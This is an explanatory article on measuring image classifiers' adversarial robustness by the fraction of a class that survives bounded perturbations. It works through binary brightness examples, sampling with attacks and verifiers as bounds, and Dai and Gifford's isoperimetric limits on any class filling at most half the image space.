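# Measuring adversarial robustness by the fraction of a class that survives perturbation

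## Inputs, classes and the fraction that survives a perturbation

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn to assign labels from examples. Someone who knows the network can often change the label it returns by altering the image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example, and a classifier is adversarially robust to the extent that such alterations fail. The subject became prominent after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues produced pairs of images that looked the same to people but received different labels. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, credit that work with much of the later interest, though they trace the field back further.

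One way to measure robustness is to take all the inputs that a classifier gives a certain label and find the fraction that keep it under every change up to a chosen size. This requires no test set and no judgement about which labels are right. If the number of possible inputs is finite, the fraction is a ratio of two whole numbers, and theorems from combinatorics apply to it. Dai and Gifford (2021) used this fraction in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* to prove limits on image classifiers in general.

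### The input space and its classes

The input space is the set of all inputs a classifier could receive. Dai and Gifford describe an image space by three numbers: n pixels along each side, h channels per pixel (one for grey images, three for red, green and blue), and a bit depth of b bits per channel. Each channel takes one of 2^b evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. An image is a list of n²h entries, so the space contains 2^(n²hb) images. For grey images 28 pixels wide with 8 bits per pixel, that is 2^6272, or roughly 10^1888, images, almost all of which look like static.

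A classifier divides this space into classes, where a class is the set of all inputs that receive the same label. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, call this set a decision region. Their networks compute a score for every label, and a label's region contains the inputs where its score is highest. Neither definition depends on what an input actually shows. The class "cat" contains every array of pixels that the classifier labels "cat", including any static that gets that label. Classes never overlap, and together they fill the space. The class share is the fraction of the space that a class occupies. The main theorem about robust fractions covers only classes with a share of at most one half.

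### The size of a change

A perturbation changes one input into another, and there are several ways to measure its size. The simplest is Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two inputs differ. The strings 10110 and 10011 differ in the third and fifth positions, so their Hamming distance is 2.

Each p-norm measures a perturbation by raising the absolute change in each entry to the power p, adding up the results and taking the pth root. With p = 1 this is the total change, and with p = 2 it is ordinary straight-line distance. By convention p = 0 counts the changed entries, which is Hamming distance again. As p grows without limit, the norm approaches the largest single change, which is called the ∞-norm. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) lists it alongside the others. If an attacker changes one channel of an image by 0.3 and another by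 0.4, the perturbation has size 2 in the 0-norm, 0.7 in the 1-norm, 0.5 in the 2-norm and 0.4 in the ∞-norm. For strings of 0s and 1s, the 0-norm and the 1-norm are equal because an entry can only change by 1.

None of these numbers measures whether a person would notice the perturbation. Dai and Gifford point out that imperceptibility is hard to define formally, so researchers measure the perturbation's size instead.

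### Robust inputs and the robust fraction

An input is robust to perturbations of size d if every input within distance d of it has the same label. Put another way, the nearest input with a different label lies more than d away. Dai and Gifford then call a class "r-robust" if it is not empty and at least a fraction r of its members are robust. The robust fraction is the largest r for which this holds:

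robust fraction = (number of robust inputs in the class) / (number of inputs in the class)

The value depends on d and on the norm, so a robust fraction means little until someone states both.

The smallest useful example uses three-bit strings, of which there are eight. A classifier labels them by majority, so strings with at most one 1 form the first class and strings with two or three 1s form the second. The first class has four members, so its class share is 1/2. The attacker can flip one bit.

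| String | After one flip | Flips needed to leave the class |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 100, 010, 001: all still in the class | 2 |
| 001 | 000 in the class; 101 and 011 outside | 1 |
| 010 | 000 in the class; 110 and 011 outside | 1 |
| 100 | 000 in the class; 110 and 101 outside | 1 |

Only 000 survives every one-bit flip, so the robust fraction at size 1 is 1/4. At size 2 it is zero, because flipping two bits can turn 000 into 011.

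Because the definition requires every flip to preserve the label, the robust fraction measures robustness to an adversary rather than to random noise. Six of the twelve possible flips in the table preserve the label, so a random flip to a random member of the class preserves its label half the time. An attacker who chooses the flip can change the label of three members out of four.

Size alone does not determine the robust fraction either. The class of strings that begin with 0 (000, 001, 010 and 011) also fills half of the space, but flipping the first bit of any member removes it from the class, so the robust fraction is 0.

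The pooled robust fraction, a single figure for the whole classifier, is the number of robust inputs in all classes divided by the size of the input space. In the majority example, 111 is the only robust member of the second class, so the pooled fraction is 2/8, again 1/4. In general, it equals the average of the classes' robust fractions, weighted by class share, so one very large class can outweigh the others.

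### Why a fraction

No classifier that uses at least two labels can meet the simpler requirement that every input be robust if the attacker may change even one entry. Dai and Gifford note that any class smaller than the whole space must contain non-robust images. This is because a path that turns an input inside the class into one outside it, one entry at a time, must leave the class at some step. The input just before that step is not robust, since changing one entry changes its label.

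Izza and Marques-Silva prove the corresponding result for real-valued inputs, where some input fails however small the permitted change. One of their examples is a linear classifier with a single input, which switches label at about 0.6946. It labels all five of its training points correctly, and the nearest of them, at 0.7, is about 0.0054 from the switch. Someone who checked only the training points would conclude that the classifier is robust to changes of 0.005, but a change of that size can flip the label of an input at 0.6946. Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that efforts to certify robustness are futile, at least where all inputs are possible and the guarantee has to be absolute.

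That conclusion seems too strong if the question is one of degree. Suppose x ranges evenly from 0 to 1 in the same example. A change of 0.005 can then flip only the inputs within 0.005 of the switch, about 1% of the total. This classifier and one that fails on nearly every input are both "not robust everywhere", but the fraction of inputs that survive distinguishes them. Li and colleagues similarly measure the probability of a failure, because full robustness is out of reach for many applications. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) instead changes the classifier, adding a label for inputs whose robustness the network cannot certify. This label separates the ordinary classes from each other.

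The path argument also shows that the smallest distance is not a useful measure of robustness. In any class smaller than the whole space, at least one member leaves the class when an attacker changes a single entry, so the smallest distance is always 1. This is true of the majority class, the class of strings beginning with 0, and every class of photographs.

Average distance to the boundary is a more serious alternative. Diochnos and colleagues define robustness this way, as the expected number of bits an attacker must flip, and call the probability of failure within a fixed budget risk. Their formulas for one simple kind of classifier show that the average does not indicate the risk at a given budget. If a classifier returns 1 only when ten particular bits of its input are all 1, an attacker needs just over 5 flips to change the label, averaged over all strings. About 17% of strings change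 label within three flips, and about 38% survive five.

For Hamming distance, the average distance from a class's members to the nearest input outside the class equals 1 plus the sum of the robust fractions at sizes 1, 2 and so on. For the majority class, this gives 1 + 1/4, which matches the average of the distances 2, 1, 1 and 1 in the table. Many different sequences of fractions have the same sum, so the fractions can't be recovered from the average distance.

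Bastani et al. (2016) had already split robustness similarly in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*. Their "adversarial frequency" is the share of inputs with an adversarial example within a set distance, and their "adversarial severity" is the average distance to the adversarial example among those inputs only. They consider frequency more important in most cases, because a network with a low frequency is robust most of the time, and would use severity to separate networks with close frequencies. The robust fraction is one minus the adversarial frequency, computed over a single class with all members weighted equally.

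A fraction measured at one perturbation size can also mislead, because the ranking of two classifiers can change with the size. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, show this with a toy data set that two classifiers both separate perfectly. At one perturbation size, the first classifier fails on half of the points and the second on none. At twice that size, the first still fails on half, but the second fails on all of them. They found a similar reversal on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, between a network trained on adversarial examples and one trained on a provable bound. When each channel could move by 1/255 of its range, the first network failed on 38% of test images and the second on 43%. At 4/255, the first failed on 68% and the second on 57%. They recommend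 plotting the failure rate at every size, a graph that *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) had introduced as the robustness curve.

### Why the inputs are uniform

Uniform sampling means drawing inputs so that every member of the input space is equally likely. Over a finite space, probabilities can then be found by counting. The class share is the chance that a random input gets a certain label, and the robust fraction is the chance that a random member of the class is robust. Dai and Gifford observe that choosing each channel value uniformly at random gives a uniform draw from the whole image space. For three bits, three coin tosses are enough. Sampling makes it possible to estimate fractions in spaces far too large to list.

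Diochnos and colleagues chose the uniform distribution over bit strings partly because many problems in learning theory already use it, and partly because they hoped that limits found there would help explain practical data. They acknowledge that their results do not cover the distributions of images or voices. Li and colleagues call a uniform distribution over the whole input space naive, because it does not correspond to meaningful inputs and failures found with it may not be meaningful either. They prefer to draw inputs from a probabilistic program, a model that generates new examples of a given category.

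Izza and Marques-Silva object that any distribution inferred from data is based on a negligible part of the input space, and that it makes other inputs unlikely without ruling them out. A uniform count avoids guesswork about which inputs will occur, but the result describes how a classifier divides up a space of images that mostly look like static. We need separate evidence to tell whether it carries over to photographs.

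### Robust accuracy

Most published robustness figures for neural networks measure robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines this as the fraction of data points for which the classifier predicts the correct class under all allowed perturbations. Robust accuracy is an average over test examples, usually photographs that people have collected and labelled. The robust fraction is an average over every member of a class, and it requires only that the label stay the same, whether or not it is correct.

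The second difference can make the numbers very different. A classifier that gives every input the same label is useless, but its robust fraction is 1 at any perturbation size. If the true label of a three-bit string is its majority bit, the majority classifier is correct before and after any flip, but its robust fraction is still 1/4. Its robust accuracy over all eight strings is also 1/4 if predictions are compared with the true label of the original string, because a flip can change the true label. Croce and colleagues avoid this problem by using perturbations small enough that the true label should stay the same. Diochnos and colleagues instead compare the prediction with the true label of the altered input, and by that standard the majority classifier makes no errors.

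Exact robust accuracy is generally intractable, so researchers compute upper and lower bounds instead. Attacks give an upper bound, because a better attack may succeed on an image that resisted the first. Verifiers, programs that try to prove an input robust, give a lower bound. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki et al., 2026) reports a network for handwritten digits where combined verifiers certified 36% of inputs and the upper bound was 48%.

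On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, the top network labels 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly, and 73.71% when an attacker may shift every channel by up to 8/255. The runner-up first scored 75.28% under attack, but a stronger attack lowered that to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports lower averages across 98 networks from the same leaderboard, 87.49% on unaltered images and 53.44% under attack.

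## Black-and-white images split by brightness

The majority classifier for three-bit strings also works on images 28 pixels wide and 28 pixels high in which every pixel is either black (0) or white (1). Each image is a string of 784 bits, so the input space contains 2^784, or about 10^236, images. The classifier counts the white pixels and returns "dark" if there are fewer than 392 and "light" otherwise.

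Images with exactly 392 white pixels make up about 2.8% of the space, and all of them go to the light class. That leaves the dark class with 48.6% of the space.

### Counting the robust images

Each flip changes the number of white pixels by one. An attacker who wants to make a dark image light does best by turning black pixels white, and every dark image has at least 393 black pixels. If the image starts with w white pixels, d flips can raise the count to w + d and no higher. The image therefore survives d flips exactly when w + d is less than 392.

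The number of images with exactly k white pixels is the binomial coefficient C(784, k), which counts the ways to choose k pixels out of 784. Robust images have at most 391 − d white pixels, so the robust fraction is a ratio of two sums:

robust fraction = [C(784, 0) + C(784, 1) + … + C(784, 391 − d)] / [C(784, 0) + C(784, 1) + … + C(784, 391)]

| Flips allowed | Most white pixels a robust image can have | Robust fraction |
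|---|---|---|
| 1 | 390 | 94.2% |
| 5 | 386 | 71.5% |
| 9 | 382 | 51.2% |
| 14 | 377 | 30.9% |
| 28 | 363 | 4.3% |
| 42 | 349 | 0.2% |

Fourteen flips alter less than 2% of the pixels but can change the label of 69% of the dark images, because nearly all dark images are just below the threshold. The number of white pixels in a random image averages 392, with a standard deviation of 14. On average, a dark image is 11.5 flips away from being light. Only the all-black image survives 391 flips.

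The dark class is also a Hamming ball, the set of all inputs within a given Hamming distance of one centre. Here the centre is the all-black image and the distance is 391. The images that survive d flips form a smaller ball around the same centre, with radius 391 − d. In a space with this many dimensions, most of a ball's members lie close to its surface, so a small reduction in the radius removes most of the ball.

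The light class has a similar robust fraction at 14 flips, 32.6%, and the pooled robust fraction for the whole classifier is 31.8%. A classifier that uses only the top left pixel has classes of about the same size, but their robust fraction is 0, like that of the three-bit strings beginning with 0.

### Estimating the fraction by sampling

Few classifiers allow such a calculation. Sampling works without a formula, and it takes four steps:

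1. Toss a fair coin for each of the 784 pixels and make the pixel white on heads, so that all images are equally likely.
2. Run the classifier and keep the image if it is in the dark class. Because all images were equally likely to begin with, the kept images are a uniform sample of the class.
3. Test each kept image for robustness to the chosen number of flips.
4. Divide the number of robust images by the number kept, and report the result with its standard error.

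The standard error measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true fraction. It equals √(p(1 − p)/m), where m is the number of images that remain after step 2 and p is the proportion of them that are robust. Out of 10,000 draws, about 4,860 land in the dark class. At 14 flips, about 1,500 of those are robust, so the estimate is about 31%, with a standard error of 0.66 percentage points. An estimate like this falls within 1.3 points of the true fraction about 95% of the time.

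Each kept image contributes one independent yes-or-no result, so the standard error depends only on the proportion and the number of images, not on the size of the input space. A sample of 4,860 large colour photographs would give the same standard error for the same proportion. Dimension can still change the robust fraction itself and make each test slower.

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) uses a more cautious formula, in which the sample size also depends only on the error and confidence level that the user chooses. Its basic method needs over 55 million samples to get within 0.05 points of the true value with 99% confidence. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. The standard error follows the same rule, so reducing it from 0.66 to 0.1 points in the dark class would take about 440,000 draws.

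Only the draws kept in step 2 count towards m. Discarding the rest takes little extra computation when the class fills nearly half of the space, but direct sampling is practical only when the event of interest is fairly common, as *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) notes.

The standard error also becomes useless when every sampled image gives the same result. At 56 flips, the true robust fraction of the dark class is about 0.005%, so a sample of 4,860 dark images contains no robust image about three times in four. The estimate and its standard error are then both zero. A Clopper–Pearson interval, calculated directly from the binomial distribution, avoids this mistake. For no robust images out of 4,860, the 95% interval runs from zero to about 0.08%. In a smaller example from *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 1% of inputs fail a test, and 100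 random draws contain no failures about 37% of the time.

### Testing a single image

Step 3 is easy for the brightness classifier, which only requires counting white pixels, but it is the hard step for a neural network. A 784-bit image has about 3.4 × 10^29 others within 14 pixel flips, and it is robust only if the network gives all of them the same label as the original. A computer that classified a billion images a second would need about ten trillion years to check them.

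Smaller perturbations are not much easier to check. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, count 1.6 × 10^10 ways to choose four pixels from 784 and 3.2 × 10^14 ways to choose six. In a black-and-white image, each choice gives one altered image. They work with grey images, where a chosen pixel can take any brightness, so each choice requires a proof covering a range of images. They consider it infeasible to check the choices one at a time beyond two pixels.

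Randomly perturbing the image cannot replace this test, because it measures robustness to noise rather than to an attacker. Baluta and colleagues call the fraction of altered images with the wrong label the adversarial density, and they warn that it differs from the distance to the nearest adversarial example. For example, twelve well-chosen flips make a dark image with 380 white pixels light, so the image is not robust at 14 flips. But flipping 14 random pixels changes the label only about once in 800 tries, because about half of the flips turn white pixels black and cancel the others.

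### Upper estimates from attacks

A successful attack shows that an image is not robust, because running the classifier on the altered image gives a new label. If an attack fails, a different one might still succeed, so counting every image that survives as robust gives only an upper estimate of the robust fraction.

This estimate can be much too high if the attack is weak. Suppose an attacker makes 100 tries on each dark image, flipping 14 random pixels each time. This attack would fail on about half of the images, so the estimate would be about 50% when the true figure is 31%. An attacker who knows to flip only black pixels would get 31%. With a neural network, researchers usually can't tell which kind of attack they have. A stronger attack can show that the old estimate was too high, but if it doesn't succeed on any more images, the estimate may still be too high.

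Some networks contain adversarial examples that standard attacks rarely find. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes SoundnessBench, a set of test problems whose designers hid adversarial examples from projected gradient descent. This attack repeatedly adjusts an input in the direction that most increases the network's error. Every problem has a successful perturbation, so a program that reports "robust" on one probably has a bug.

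### Lower estimates from verifiers

That competition tests verifiers, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives two standard definitions for judging them. A verifier is sound if every input it reports as robust is robust, and complete if it reports every robust input as robust. Counting the proofs from a sound but incomplete verifier underestimates the robust fraction, since some robust images will have no proof.

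Incomplete verifiers usually simplify the network. The exact set of scores that a network can produce under all allowed perturbations has a complicated shape, so the verifier replaces it with a simpler, larger set that contains it. If the original label has the highest score everywhere in the larger set, it also does in the exact set, and the image is robust. If another label has the highest score at some point in the larger set, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce that point.

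The certified fraction can depend more on the choice of simplification than on the network. In one of Maleki and Adibi's experiments, each pixel of a handwritten digit could change by up to 0.1. A fast verifier certified 42% of the digits, while a more exact one certified 88% but took about five and a half hours per digit. An attack succeeded on 10%, so the true figure for those digits was between 88% and 90%. Without the slower verifier, the range would have been 42% to 90%. The experiment also included a second network of the same design, which its developers had trained with a related method. The fast verifier certified 82% for this network, and the slower one again certified 88%. The fast verifier alone would therefore have made the second network seem almost twice as robust as the first.

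When perturbations are measured by the number of changed pixels, recent verifiers reduce the work by grouping pixels. If a proof covers every possible change to a set of 50 pixels, it also covers every change to any six pixels in that set. The verifier therefore looks for large sets that together contain every possible group of six. For example, seven sets of three pixels are enough to cover all 21 pairs that can be formed from seven pixels. When the verifier can't prove a large set safe, it splits the set into smaller ones and checks those.

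In *FocusBranch*, Deng, He and colleagues (2026) extended this method by also letting the verifier fix some of the changed pixels and limit how many others can change. They tested a 512-neuron network on 100 handwritten digits, after running an attack to remove the digits that were clearly not robust. The earlier verifier in the table is the strongest one they compared with their own.

| Pixels the attacker may change | Proved robust by the earlier verifier | Proved robust by FocusBranch | Survived the attack |
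|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 4 | 67 | 70 | 72 |
| 5 | 30 | 52 | 57 |
| 6 | 13 | 29 | 46 |

At three pixels, the upper and lower estimates meet, so exactly 90 of the 100 digits are robust. At six pixels, between 29 and 46 are. FocusBranch would settle every case with unlimited time and an exact solver, but Deng and colleagues stopped it after 30 minutes per digit. They report that the computation required still limits the method to networks with up to thousands of neurons.

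Such a result is uncertain because of both sampling error and the gap between the estimates, and a larger sample reduces only the sampling error. With 100 images, the standard error of each estimate at six pixels is about 5 points. Testing 10,000 images would reduce it to about 0.5 points, but the 17-point gap between the estimates would probably remain. Closing that gap requires a better attack, a better verifier or more computing time. The same is true of uniformly random images, although their gap could be very different in size from the gap for digits.

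Lower estimates also depend on the proof applying to the deployed network. *No Soundness in the Real World* points out that verifiers described as sound usually analyze an ideal network with exact arithmetic. Computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, so the deployed network may give a different label from the ideal one. A verifier can therefore prove a statement about the ideal network that is false for the deployed one.

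### Larger images and more colours

The brightness classifier has none of these difficulties, which makes it useful for proving theorems. Dai and Gifford define a general version for n-by-n images with h channels and any bit depth. It adds up all n²h channel values and returns 0 if the total is less than n²h/2 and 1 otherwise. With n = 28, one channel and one bit per channel, this is the dark and light classifier.

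By their Theorem 2, for every c greater than 0, at least a fraction 1 − 4c of the class with label 0 is robust to changes to c√h·n − 2 channels. With c = 1/8, at least half of the class survives any change to 123 of the million pixels in a single-channel image that is 1,000 pixels on each side.

The central limit theorem explains why the size of the change grows with √h·n. The total brightness of a random image is a sum of n²h independent values, so its distribution is close to a bell curve with a standard deviation proportional to √h·n. Changing one channel can raise the total by at most 1, so an attacker who changes c√h·n channels can only affect images whose total is within c√h·n of the threshold. That distance is a fixed number of standard deviations, so these images make up about the same share of the class however large the images are.

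For black-and-white images the standard deviation is n/2, and the bell curve approximates the exact sums well. Changing n/2 pixels reaches one standard deviation below the threshold, and about 32% of the lower half of a bell curve lies below that point. The exact figure for n = 28 and 14 flips was 30.9%. For n = 280, 140 flips leave 31.6% of the class. The attacker needs ten times as many flips in the larger image, but it has a hundred times as many pixels, so the share of pixels that must change falls from 1.8% to 0.18%.

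The bell curve is only an approximation, and Dai and Gifford's full proof avoids it. They start from the fact that in N fair coin tosses, no particular number of heads has a probability above 1/√N. For the 784-pixel images, no particular number of white pixels therefore accounts for more than 1/28 of the space. The dark images that fail at size d have between 392 − d and 391 white pixels. There are d such counts, so these images fill at most d/28 of the space.

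To cover other bit depths, Dai and Gifford split each channel value into its highest bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a remainder that is symmetric around its average. They prove that totals well below the threshold are at least as likely after the remainders are added, apart from small rounding terms.

The guarantee is weak for small images. With n = 28 and one channel, 1 − 4c equals 1 − (d + 2)/7. The theorem therefore guarantees that at least 57% of the class survives one flip and at least 14% survives four, but it guarantees nothing for five or more. The true figures are 94% for one flip, 77% for four and 71% for five. Much of the difference arises because the theorem uses a single formula for every bit depth. Applying the d/28 bound directly to black-and-white images guarantees 93% at one flip and 63% at five.

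The theorem has a second part for p-norms with p of 2 or more, where bit depth does matter. With b bits per channel, two images that differ in a channel differ by at least 1/(2^b − 1), the gap between neighbouring values. An attacker who has to change more than D channels must therefore make a change with a p-norm above D^(1/p)/(2^b − 1). The denominator is 1 for black-and-white images and 255 for images with 8 bits per channel, so the guaranteed minimum size of the change is 255 times smaller at 8 bits.

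Dai and Gifford introduced the brightness classifier to test their upper limit on the robustness of any class that fills at most half of the space. For a fixed robust fraction, the number of channels in that limit also grows in proportion to n. The brightness classifier's robustness grows at the same rate, so the limit is within a constant factor of the best possible.

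## Any class that fills at most half of the image space

When an attacker can flip 14 of the 784 pixels, only 31% of the dark class survives. Dai and Gifford prove that no classifier, however well designed, can make a class withstand far larger changes if that class fills at most half of the image space.

Their Theorem 1 covers images with n pixels along each side and h channels per pixel. For every number c greater than 0, a non-empty class with a share of at most one half satisfies:

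robust fraction at size 2 + c√h·n < 2e^(−2c²)

The size is the number of changed channels, and e is about 2.718. As c rises, the permitted change grows steadily and the bound falls quickly. Less than 27.1% of the class survives when c = 1, and less than 0.07% when c = 2. Below about c = 0.59, the bound is greater than 1, so the theorem gives no information.

The theorem limits only the size of a class, not how the classifier works, so it holds for a neural network, a lookup table or a coin tossed once for each image. Dai and Gifford call a class "interesting" if it is not empty and contains at most half of the images, because a larger class must contain a great deal of static. Their *Fundamental limits on the robustness of image classifiers*, the version presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2023, states the condition directly as taking up at most half of the image space. Classes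 don't overlap, so at most one class of any classifier can exceed this limit.

### Sets that grow as slowly as possible

The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that gives the least that a set of a given size can grow when everything near it is added. In the oldest example, a disc has the shortest boundary of all regions in the plane with the same area. *Isoperimetry in integer lattices* (Barber and Erde, 2017) describes the corresponding problems for graphs, which are networks of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges).

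Dai and Gifford treat the image space as a Hamming graph, in which every image is a vertex and an edge joins two images that differ in exactly one channel. The Hamming distance between two images is the number of edges on the shortest path between them, so an attacker who can change k channels can reach any image at most k edges away.

A set of vertices in a graph has two kinds of boundary. The edge boundary counts the edges that lead out of the set, and the vertex boundary counts the outside vertices that those edges reach. Barber and Erde note that the sets with the smallest edge boundary for their size are very different from those with the smallest vertex boundary. For strings of 0s and 1s, the sets that minimize the edge boundary include subcubes, which are made by fixing some positions and leaving the others free. Lawrence Harper proved that the sets that minimize the vertex boundary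 include Hamming balls.

One class can resist random noise better than another but resist an attacker less well. Among the three-bit strings, those that begin with 0 form a subcube, while the majority class is a Hamming ball. Each class has 12 possible single-bit flips of its members, of which 8 stay inside the subcube and 6 stay inside the ball. The subcube therefore resists random flips better, even though its robust fraction is 0 and the ball's is 1/4.

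Bezrukov's *Some New Solutions of a Discrete Isoperimetric Problem in the Hamming Space* states Harper's problem as finding the sets of a given size with the most inner vertices, which are vertices whose neighbours all belong to the set. For a class of images, the inner vertices are exactly the images that survive any single change. In the three-bit case, an inner vertex and its three neighbours make four strings, so a class of four strings can have at most one inner vertex, and the majority class has one.

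Harper's theorem also applies to black-and-white images 28 pixels wide. The dark class is a Hamming ball, so no class with the same number of images has a higher robust fraction at any number of flips. At 14 flips, that maximum is 30.9%. Other classes may match it, since Bezrukov points out that the best set is not always unique.

### Why the robust images would outgrow their class

An image survives k changes if every image within k changes of it has the same label. So if we take the images in a class that survive k changes and add every image within k changes of any of them, the enlarged set still lies inside the class. It therefore can't be larger than the class, which limits how many images can survive. The rest of the proof calculates that limit.

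With two brightness levels per channel, the best sets are Hamming balls. With more levels, the best sets of different sizes do not fit inside one another, as Barber and Erde explain, and Harper instead solved a continuous approximation. The bound that Dai and Gifford take from this work compares images with coin tosses. If a fraction p of the brightness levels are labelled heads, the number of channels in a random image that have a heads level behaves like the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p, where N = n²h is the number of channels.

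The set of images with at most r heads fills a share of the space equal to the chance of at most r heads in N tosses. Each change an attacker makes can turn one more channel into heads, so after k changes the set has grown to all images with at most r + k heads. By Harper's inequality, every set grows at least as much as the slowest-growing set of this form with the same starting share. In the inequality, p can be any value between 0 and 1.

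Dai and Gifford next bound how slowly these coin-toss sets can grow. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random quantities, implies that the number of heads is at least k below its average with probability at most e^(−2k²/N). The median number of heads is within 1 of the average, and the chance of getting at most the median is at least one half. From these facts, they show that lowering the threshold from the median by k leaves at most a fraction 2e^(−2(k−1)²/N) of the set. They also show that the fraction left is no larger when the threshold starts below the median.

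In the other direction, k changes multiply the size of a set by at least ½e^(2(k−1)²/N), as long as the enlarged set fills no more than half of the space. The proof uses the condition on class share to meet this requirement.

Finally, set k = c√N + 2. Even if k has to be rounded down to a whole number, k − 1 is greater than c√N, so the multiplier is greater than ½e^(2c²). If the robust images made up at least a fraction 2e^(−2c²) of the class, multiplying their number by more than ½e^(2c²) would give more images than the class contains, which is the contradiction. Since √N = √h·n, the number of changes matches the theorem.

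The preprint mistakenly gives the multiplier at this step as 2e^(2c²). The preceding bound gives only ½e^(2c²), but this smaller factor is enough for the proof, so the theorem is unaffected.

### A colour image 224 pixels wide

Many image classifiers take colour images with 224 pixels on each side and 8 bits per channel. Such an image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 channels, and √h·n is about 388.

Setting 2e^(−2c²) equal to 0.01 gives c = 1.63, and 2 + 1.63 × 388 is about 634. So in any class that fills at most half of the image space, fewer than 1% of the images survive every change to 634 channels, which is 0.42% of all channels. Fewer than half survive every change to 326 channels.

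The attacker may change each of those channels in a different pixel. Dai and Gifford remark that the argument also works with whole pixels as the unit, which gives a bound of 2 + cn pixels regardless of the number of channels. For these images, less than 1% of the class survives every change to 367 of the 50,176 pixels.

As with the brightness classifier, the attacker has to alter a smaller share of the image as images get larger. Dai and Gifford also compare the limit with the typical distance between images. Two random 224-pixel images differ in about 149,940 channels on average, while 99% of the images in a class are within 634 channels of some image with another label.

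### What "optimal up to a constant" means

The guarantee for the brightness classifier in Theorem 2 grows in proportion to n, as this limit does, so Dai and Gifford call the limit asymptotically optimal up to a constant factor. A proof that a particular classifier fails at a much smaller perturbation size, such as one proportional to the logarithm of n, must use some further property of that classifier.

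The constant can still be large. For single-channel images and a robust fraction of one half, Theorem 1 gives a limit of about 0.83n + 2 channels, while Theorem 2 guarantees only n/8 − 2. For the 224-pixel colour images and a robust fraction of 1%, the limit is 634 channels and the guarantee is 94.

Most of that gap comes from the proofs. The brightness classifier's total has a standard deviation of about 112 on these images. An attacker can raise the total by 1 per change by turning black channels fully bright, and a normal approximation puts the 1% point at about 290 changes. A slightly different classifier does better. It counts the channels with brightness from 128 to 255 and returns one label if fewer than half qualify and another otherwise. Small differences in brightness no longer matter, and the attacker has to push channels across the midpoint one at a time. The count has a standard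 deviation of 194, so the class with the lower counts withstands more changes.

| Share of the class that survives | Channel changes allowed by Theorem 1 | Channel changes for the midpoint classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 326 | 131 |
| 10% | 477 | 319 |
| 1% | 634 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 759 | 638 |
| One in a million | 1,047 | 949 |

When 1% of the class has to survive, the limit is about 27% above what this simple classifier achieves. Nearly all of the difference comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which overstates how often a count falls far below its average. The limit is looser when half of the class has to survive. The midpoint classifier reaches 40% of it in that case, so the true maximum is between 40% and 100% of the limit.

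For the small black-and-white images, the theorem is less useful than an exact count. It gives no information below 19 flips. At 28 flips, it allows a robust fraction of up to 36%, but the dark class, the most robust class of its size, has a robust fraction of 4.3%.

### Other ways of measuring the change

A limit on the number of changed channels also limits the size of the perturbation in every p-norm. Each channel can change by at most 1, so its change raised to the power p is also at most 1. If an attacker changes D channels, the 1-norm of the perturbation is therefore at most D and the 2-norm is at most √D. For the 224-pixel images, the 1% limit is 634 in the 1-norm and about 25.2 in the 2-norm.

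The 2-norm figure assumes the worst case for the attacker, in which every changed channel goes from black to full brightness. With 8 bits per channel, an attacker can often use much smaller steps. Suppose the attacker has to raise the total brightness of an image by 290. In a black-and-white image this takes 290 changes of size 1, and the 2-norm is √290, about 17. With 8 bits, the attacker can instead raise 73,950 channels by 1/255 each, which gives a 2-norm of about 1.07. Finer steps help the attacker because the 2-norm squares each change, so small changes add very little to it. In the 1-norm both perturbations have size 290.

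Dai and Gifford's Theorem 3 proves that this happens for all classifiers. With b bits per channel, a class that fills at most half of the space has a robust fraction below 2e^(−c²/2) at a 2-norm of:

c + 2√h·n / 2^b

The proof moves from separate images to a continuous cube, with one dimension for each channel. Each image gets its own small box in the cube, with sides of length 1/2^b, and every point in the box takes the image's label. The attacker starts at an image in the class and goes through three steps:

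1. Jump to a random point in the image's box.
2. Move a distance of at most c to a point in a box with another label.
3. Jump to the image that owns that box.

Each of the two jumps has length at most √h·n/2^b, the distance between opposite corners of a box. By an isoperimetric inequality for the cube, the second step fails with probability below 2e^(−c²/2). *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* also derives its limits for classifiers from isoperimetric inequalities.

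For the 224-pixel images at 8 bits, a robust fraction of 1% requires c = 3.26, and the two jumps add 3.03, so the limit is about 6.3, a quarter of the figure from Theorem 1. Two random images are about 159 apart on average. A perturbation with a 2-norm of 6.3 spread evenly over the image would move each channel by about 4 of its 255 steps. The theorem does not guarantee an even spread, and changing 39 channels from black to full brightness gives nearly the same 2-norm.

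Greater bit depth makes the boxes smaller and the jumps shorter. The limit is 15.4 at 6 bits, 6.3 at 8 bits and 3.4 at 12 bits, and it approaches 3.26 as the number of bits grows, regardless of image size. At 5 bits or fewer, the jumps are so long that Theorem 1 gives the better limit.

The 2-norm limit is looser than necessary. Dai and Gifford's proof drops a factor of √(2π), about 2.5, from the inequality for the cube. Keeping it would reduce the 8-bit limit from 6.3 to about 4.3. For comparison, 1% of the brightness classifier's lower class survives perturbations with a 2-norm of about 1.07.

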